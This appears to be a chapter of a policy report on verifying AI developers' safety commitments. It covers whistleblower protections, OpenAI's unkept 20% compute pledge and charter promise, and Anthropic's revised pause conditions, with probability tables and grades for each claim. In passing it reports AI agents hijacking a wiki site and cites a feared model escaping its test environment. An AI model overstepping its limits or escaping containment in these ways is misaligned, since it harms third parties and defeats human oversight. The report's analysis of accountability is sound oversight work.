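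Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to SB 53 reduced the number of people who qualify for its whistleblower protection. An engineer who maintains data centres and notices a secret training run may not qualify, because assessing safety risks is not part of the engineer's job. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the engineer for reporting a suspected violation of law to the government or within the company.

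SB 53 protects qualifying employees who report that a developer has violated it. An employee who sees that a safeguard required by the company's framework is missing can therefore report it without showing that a catastrophe was likely. The law protects warnings about dangers only when the danger reaches its threshold for a catastrophic risk, a limit that Sayidali and colleagues criticise.

European law protects a wider range of people, and it sometimes lets them go public, such as when an authority has failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. The European Commission's AI Office opened a channel for secure, anonymous reports in November 2025, and people who report breaches of the AI Act gained protection in August 2026. An engineer in San Francisco can send the office a tip but would probably struggle to get a Californian court to apply European rules on dismissal.

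Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the American bill in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed almost the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and this version would also cover contractors. Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the bill's value with the example of an employee who foresaw that a model might break out of its test environment and told a government body. They think it is unclear whether current law would protect that employee. The bill would protect the employee if they reasonably believed that the danger was substantial and specific. It would also stop companies from using contracts signed in advance to force such disputes into private arbitration.

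None of the three would clearly protect an employee who privately told an outside safety group about a danger. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI, made this point about existing law after the October dismissals. He also thought the law probably should not protect such disclosures, though he withheld judgement on whether OpenAI had acted rightly. The gap matters more now that outside evaluators work inside developers, because an employee may talk to METR every day with the company's permission and still have no clear protection for telling it something the company wanted to withhold.

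An employee who is dismissed after reporting a concern has to show that the two are linked, even if the law protects the report. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. It accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies, and said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections. Under SB 53, if a qualifying employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must give clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

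### What companies promise their staff

OpenAI published its *Raising Concerns Policy* in October 2024, a few months after the dispute over exit agreements. The policy offers an anonymous hotline, forbids retaliation and confirms that employees may report to government agencies. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of the same month, Anthropic promised that staff could report violations of the policy anonymously, would be protected from retaliation, and could go to the board if the complaint concerned the official in charge.

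Anthropic also promised that no non-disparagement clause would stop former staff from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause existed. An Anthropic co-founder acknowledged in July 2024, after criticism from Oliver Habryka, that some of the company's past severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and released the signers from the parts that restricted raising safety concerns. Google's code of conduct forbids retaliation in general terms but has no comparable provisions on AI safety.

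Anthropic's promise about contract clauses is the easiest of these to check, because any former employee can show an agreement to a journalist without breaking it. Retaliation is harder to detect, because a manager can give someone dull work or a poor review without mentioning the complaint that prompted it. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, so an auditor could submit a test report and see how the developer responds.

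### What silence proves

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer has broken a promise. If it has, *n* employees know, and each would report the breach publicly with probability *p*. The chance that nobody does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After a period of silence, the chance that the developer broke its promise is

0.20 × (1 − *p*)ⁿ ÷ (0.80 + 0.20 × (1 − *p*)ⁿ).

| Employees who know | Chance that each reports | Chance of at least one report | Chance of a breach after silence |
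|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 64% | 8% |
| 20 | 1% | 18% | 17% |
| 3 | 5% | 14% | 18% |

If 20 employees are each 5% likely to report, their silence cuts an outsider's suspicion by more than half. If fear reduces that chance to 1%, their silence is almost no evidence. Nobody knows the true percentages, but the calculation shows that silence can lose most of its value as evidence of a company's honesty even if the company hasn't silenced its staff completely.

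The figures in the table are calculated as if employees decided independently and nobody reported a breach that did not happen. But colleagues share managers, lawyers and news of who has just lost a job, so they may become bolder or more afraid together. Suppose the mood is equally likely to be open, with each of the 20 having a 10% chance of reporting, or fearful, with nobody reporting. Each employee's average chance of reporting is still 5%, but the chance of at least one report falls from 64% to 44%, and silence lowers the suspicion of a breach only to about 12%.

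Employees are also a weaker check when each knows only part of a project. If 20 employees each see one part, only one in five would recognise a breach, and each has a 5% chance of reporting a breach they recognise, then the chance that any given employee reports it is 1%. Keeping a promise to protect model weights can make other promises harder to check, because good security limits access to staff whose jobs require it, which leaves fewer potential witnesses.

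The calculation also counts only reports that reach the outsider. The two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives raised a warning, but the public did not see it. Nolan describes another case, in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site. The company reportedly knew for months, and the public learned of it from independent researchers. Anyone who took the lack of a whistleblower that spring or summer as a sign that all was well would have been mistaken.

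An auditor could estimate some of these numbers through an independent, anonymous survey asking staff whether they would report a serious breach and to whom. People may overstate their willingness to report, but a sharp fall in the share who say they would would still be a warning. A company could also publish how many concerns its staff raised and what it did about them. A count of zero at a company with thousands of employees should worry readers more than a moderate number.

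### Relying on insiders despite the risks

Employees can misunderstand what they see. An engineer who notices that someone has switched off a monitor may not know that another team has already replaced it. A disgruntled employee can also choose emails that make a reasonable decision look reckless. Journalists and regulators can reduce these risks by asking for documents and a second source, but they rarely see the whole record. In the case of the two emails, later events supported the employees' concern, because OpenAI's monitoring did not catch the Hugging Face attack in time.

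Security is a more serious objection, because a disclosure that exposes a breach can also give rivals or foreign states a valuable secret. According to Nolan, Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information in the October investigation was about the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. That month the company also disclosed finding a recording device in an executive conference room, and Free Press Journal reported the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly planting one. A company in that position has good reason to investigate unexplained contact with outsiders. The White House commitments even included setting up insider-threat programmes. But employees know that the tools used to find spies, such as checks on messages and downloads, also find whistleblowers.

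A confidential channel to a capable public authority would resolve much of this conflict. The Attorney General or the AI Office can receive a trade secret without publishing it, and can demand the records that put a partial account in context. Legal protection for such reports should therefore cover every employee and contractor, whatever their job title. The case for protecting disclosures to any outside group an employee trusts is weaker, because the company could not control who learned how its systems work. As a sensible middle course, legislators could also protect disclosures to an evaluator that the company has already admitted and that has agreed to keep secrets.

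The press would still matter when an authority ignores a report or lacks the expertise to understand it. OpenAI changed its exit agreements because of news coverage, without an order from a regulator.

### Claims that only insiders are likely to expose

Outsiders rely almost entirely on employees for evidence about some claims, such as that managers did not press staff to cut safety tests short, that no privileged customer has a secret exemption from safeguards, and that employees do not use a restricted model for forbidden research under another label. They rely on insiders nearly as much to check that a developer hid nothing important from its auditor and that it did not fine-tune a small model on customers' data. Military use on classified networks is the hardest to check because so few insiders could report a breach.

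Developers' promises to their staff also need grades. The wording of these promises is easy to check, but a company's claim that it never punishes people for raising concerns belongs in grade 3, because the people who know best whether it is true may be too frightened to speak.

| Claim | Grade in December 2026 | Grade with methods in development |
|---|---|---|
| The company has published a policy against retaliation | 1 | 1 |
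| Its standard exit agreement does not bar criticism | 2 | 2 |
| No former employee is under a secret agreement to stay silent | 3 | 3 |
| The anonymous reporting channel works | 2 | 2 |
| The three researchers broke OpenAI's rules on sensitive information | 2 | 2 |
| OpenAI did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns | 3 | 3 |
| The company never retaliates against staff who raise concerns | 3 | 3, with better evidence from anonymous surveys |
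| An employee who learned of a serious breach would report it | 4 | 4, with partial evidence from anonymous surveys |

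## Promises about future decisions: safety resources, stopping and keeping the rules

Employees can report what a company has done or is planning, but not a decision nobody has made yet. Several important promises depend on future decisions. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to safety research and said it would stop competing with a safer rival. Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Outsiders can check part of each promise, because past spending leaves records and old versions of a policy stay in archives. But they can't check how a future board will vote if keeping a promise could mean losing the company's lead.

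### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ten months later the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that six people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to 20%. Managers gave it far less in the quarterly budget and routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. These sources were anonymous and disagreed about whether the trouble began before or after Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023. But Leike complained under his own name that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

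OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike publicly and described an approach to safety that relied more on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. That approach may explain why they valued the team's research less, but not what happened to the 20%.

Four people who worked on or closely with the team later told The New Yorker that it had between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power, according to extracts in thezvi's *OpenAI #16* (April 2026). A researcher on the team said most of this was on the oldest chips. When Leike complained, the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, reportedly told him that the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers believed that OpenAI kept better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

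The promised 20% and the reported 1% to 2% are shares of different totals. The promise referred to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, whereas the New Yorker's sources compared the team's share with the company's computing power as a whole. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI also never told the team how to spread the 20% over four years. Suppose the company had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023. The three readings this source mentioned would then give the team very different amounts:

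| Reading | Chips in each of the first three years | Chips in the fourth year | Total chip-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| 5% every year | 5,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| 1% for three years, then the rest | 1,000 | 17,000 | 20,000 |

If OpenAI's fleet doubled in the first year, 2% of it would be 4,000 chips, too few for either of the first two readings. If the fleet tripled, 2% would be 6,000 chips, enough for the second. On the third reading, the team was getting its share when OpenAI disbanded it, and nobody could show a breach before July 2027. Few people would have understood the announcement that way, least of all the staff who stayed because of the pledge, which Leike called "a pretty effective retention tool".

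An auditor with OpenAI's budgets and job logs could work out what the team received, after adjusting for the age of the chips. But the auditor couldn't tell whether OpenAI had kept its promise without knowing which reading of it the company meant.

### Stepping aside for a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" rival that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. AGI is, roughly, a single system as capable as a person. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

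OpenAI named nobody to estimate a rival's chance of building AGI or to judge the rival's values, so in practice it would decide both itself. Anthropic is the obvious candidate for such a rival, since its founders left OpenAI after disputes that included safety. Suppose OpenAI's board gave Anthropic a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. The board could still decline to act because it expected OpenAI to build AGI first, or because it distrusted Anthropic's values. If Anthropic then failed, that would not show the 60% estimate was wrong.

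In 2019 Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, made preserving this promise his first safety demand in negotiations with Microsoft. According to the New Yorker extracts, he then found that the draft contract let Microsoft block any merger. Altman at first denied that the provision existed, and now says he doesn't remember the exchange. OpenAI could still have helped a rival in other ways, but it would have needed Microsoft's consent to merge, which is the most complete form of help.

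The promise was still in the charter on OpenAI's website in September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers from two advocacy groups, one of which sued OpenAI later that month. OpenAI had left the promise out of the new principles it published in April, and Euronews (2026) took this to mean that the company would no longer step aside. OpenAI's 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had to approve its new corporate structure, require it to publish the charter. The campaigners asked OpenAI to confirm that it was still committed to the promise and to describe how it would carry it out, because the company had said little publicly about its position.

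### Anthropic's conditions for a pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. It has since changed the promise and its exceptions.

| Version | What Anthropic promised | What would release it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | To pause training or delay release if safeguards fell behind | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
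| 2.0, October 2024 | The same | A rival that passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | To delay a "highly capable" model if needed to contain the risk while Anthropic had a clear lead, or to match competitors that all had strong safeguards | Loss of the lead, or insufficient evidence about the competitors |

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines a model as "highly capable" if it could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI seems to be doubling the pace of AI progress. A model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon would not trigger either of the promised delays. Anthropic promises other safeguards for such models and says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the policy does not cover.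 In November it chose to delay a pretraining run.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the 2026 rewrite. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. Governments had moved slowly, and no company could meet the strictest security requirements alone. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

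Zvi objected that people had relied on the old promise when deciding whether to support Anthropic or work there. Habryka said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Both men thought the old policy was unworkable or mistaken, and Zvi thanked Anthropic for abandoning it openly, but they thought the company should still answer for breaking its word. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, so dropping the promise did not violate the text. The dispute is over whether Anthropic let people believe it had made a firmer promise.

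GovAI was more sympathetic. Its researchers had never thought a pause was likely, and concluded that honesty about this was better than a promise Anthropic would not keep. But they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Anyone can follow these revisions because Anthropic keeps the old versions online with a list of changes. In 2024 Anthropic also admitted that it had completed one round of tests three days late. It could identify that breach because the policy set a three-month interval for testing. The next version extended the interval to six months.

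### Why inspection cannot settle a claim about the future

An auditor with complete access to OpenAI in July 2023 could have checked whether the company had budgeted for the promised chips. If it hadn't, that would have been a useful warning. But even if it had, the auditor could not have known whether managers would cut them after the fight over Altman's dismissal four months later. Kahn's sources said that when Sutskever stepped back, the team lost the only person with enough influence to get it computing power.

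The auditor could also have asked every executive whether they meant to keep the promise. Even if they had all answered honestly, the auditor would have learned only what they intended that summer, and some of the executives would later leave. OpenAI is reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, so its directors may soon face pressure from new investors too.

Outside evaluators also cannot change a company's behaviour by themselves, as Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht (2026) in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*.

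### Making a later breach harder

A company can make a promise more credible by entering an arrangement that limits its freedom to break the promise. Outsiders still can't check the future decision, but they can check whether the arrangement exists and how much the company would lose by getting out of it.

Escrow would have suited the 20% pledge. OpenAI could have paid a cloud company in advance and let an independent trustee release the computing time to alignment researchers each quarter. An auditor could then have confirmed the payment in 2023. If OpenAI disbanded its team, the trustee could have given the remaining time to researchers elsewhere. The agreement would have had to specify the type of chip, or the researchers might again have received the oldest chips.

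A financial penalty could also have supported the pledge, if it was large enough. Suppose a company gains *B* by breaking a promise, and there is a probability *q* that someone proves the breach and collects a penalty *L*. On money alone, the company has a reason to keep its word only if

*q* × *L* > *B*.

The New Yorker estimated that the promised computing power was potentially worth more than $1 billion. If OpenAI stood to save that much by breaking its promise and expected a 25% chance of having to pay a penalty, the penalty would have to exceed $4 billion to deter it. Damage to a company's reputation can also be a deterrent, but losing several safety researchers did not make OpenAI provide the computing power.

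OpenAI could back its promise to step aside by signing a contract with a named rival in advance. The contract would need an independent panel to decide whether the promise had been triggered, and a list of the help OpenAI owed, such as staff or computing power. The rival could then sue if OpenAI refused. Lawyers would have to design the contract carefully, because an agreement between rivals to stop competing may break competition law. OpenAI instead plans to settle the details case by case, which leaves this work until it has the most to lose by agreeing.

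The charter itself gives weaker protection. Deleting the promise would raise questions about OpenAI's agreements with the two attorneys general. But the attorneys general would find it much harder to make OpenAI act on the promise, because they would have to show that a rival had met conditions the company never defined.

An outside veto can help enforce a pause. The safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board can halt model releases. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested two delays and met no resistance. That is better evidence than an unused written power, though the public does not know which models were involved or why. In September Kolter was still the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the company's board. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff.

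Anthropic's policy gives its Long-Term Benefit Trust a veto in one situation. If the company justifies going ahead largely by comparing its risks with those of competitors, both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report. But the board only has to consult the Trust before changing the policy, so it could remove the veto before the company relies on that comparison. The veto would be harder to remove if the Trust also had to approve such changes.

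California's law penalizes a developer that breaks its published framework, so a pause rule in that framework can carry penalties. But a developer can put its stricter promises in a different document. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the Californian and European rules. According to Not For Private Gain, the new framework omits the older Preparedness Framework's promise to stop further development when a model reaches the "Critical" level. Anthropic also uses a separate document for its legal duties. To make a promised pause enforceable, legislators would have to require the pause itself, or require companies to include every published safety commitment in the framework the state enforces.

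### When keeping a promise does harm

Developers have a serious argument against binding themselves too tightly. Altman told The New Yorker, as The Decoder reported, that "things change extremely quickly" in AI. A company that reserved a fifth of its chips for one line of research might find that its researchers needed more laboratory staff or a different method. A company that stopped until it could keep out the most capable state hackers might wait for years while a less careful rival took the lead.

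Strict rules can also distort the evidence. GovAI noted that Anthropic's old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could have forced it to pause. A company may report a danger sooner if the report doesn't automatically require a pause.

This argument supports making conditional promises more than it supports dropping a promise that becomes burdensome. Anthropic's 2024 policy already allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. GovAI replied that relying on this exception would have tempted Anthropic to claim that its models added little risk. But the company may face the same temptation under the new policy, which lets it justify a release by comparing itself with competitors.

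Companies can leave room for new circumstances without being the only judge of whether they have arisen. An outside body could decide whether an exception applies, and a delay before any weakening took effect would give staff, customers and regulators time to object. Anthropic promises to publish a revised policy on or before the day it takes effect, so there may be no warning. It could instead promise 90 days' notice of any weaker version and apply the old rules to models already in training. Outsiders could check the notice period by comparing the date a policy was published with the date it took effect.

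### Grading promises about later choices

Claims about published wording belong in grade 1, and claims about past spending and decisions belong in grade 2. A claim about what a board would do in the future stays in grade 4, no matter what evidence an auditor gathers today.

| Claim | Grade in December 2026 | Grade with methods in development |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's published charter still contains the promise to step aside | 1 | 1 |
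| Anthropic changed its conditions for a pause in February 2026 | 1 | 1 |
| The Superalignment team received a stated amount of computing power | 2 | 2 |
| OpenAI kept the 20% pledge | 2 on a fixed yearly schedule; 4 if it may leave most of the spending to the last year | 2, for future pledges that define the total and the schedule |
| OpenAI's safety committee has delayed model releases | 2 | 2 |
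| OpenAI would step aside for a qualifying rival | 4 | 4, though a contract would make it more credible |
| Anthropic would pause when its policy requires it | 4 | 4, though a firmer veto would make it more credible |
| Anthropic will not weaken its conditions again | 4 | 4, though a notice period would expose changes earlier |
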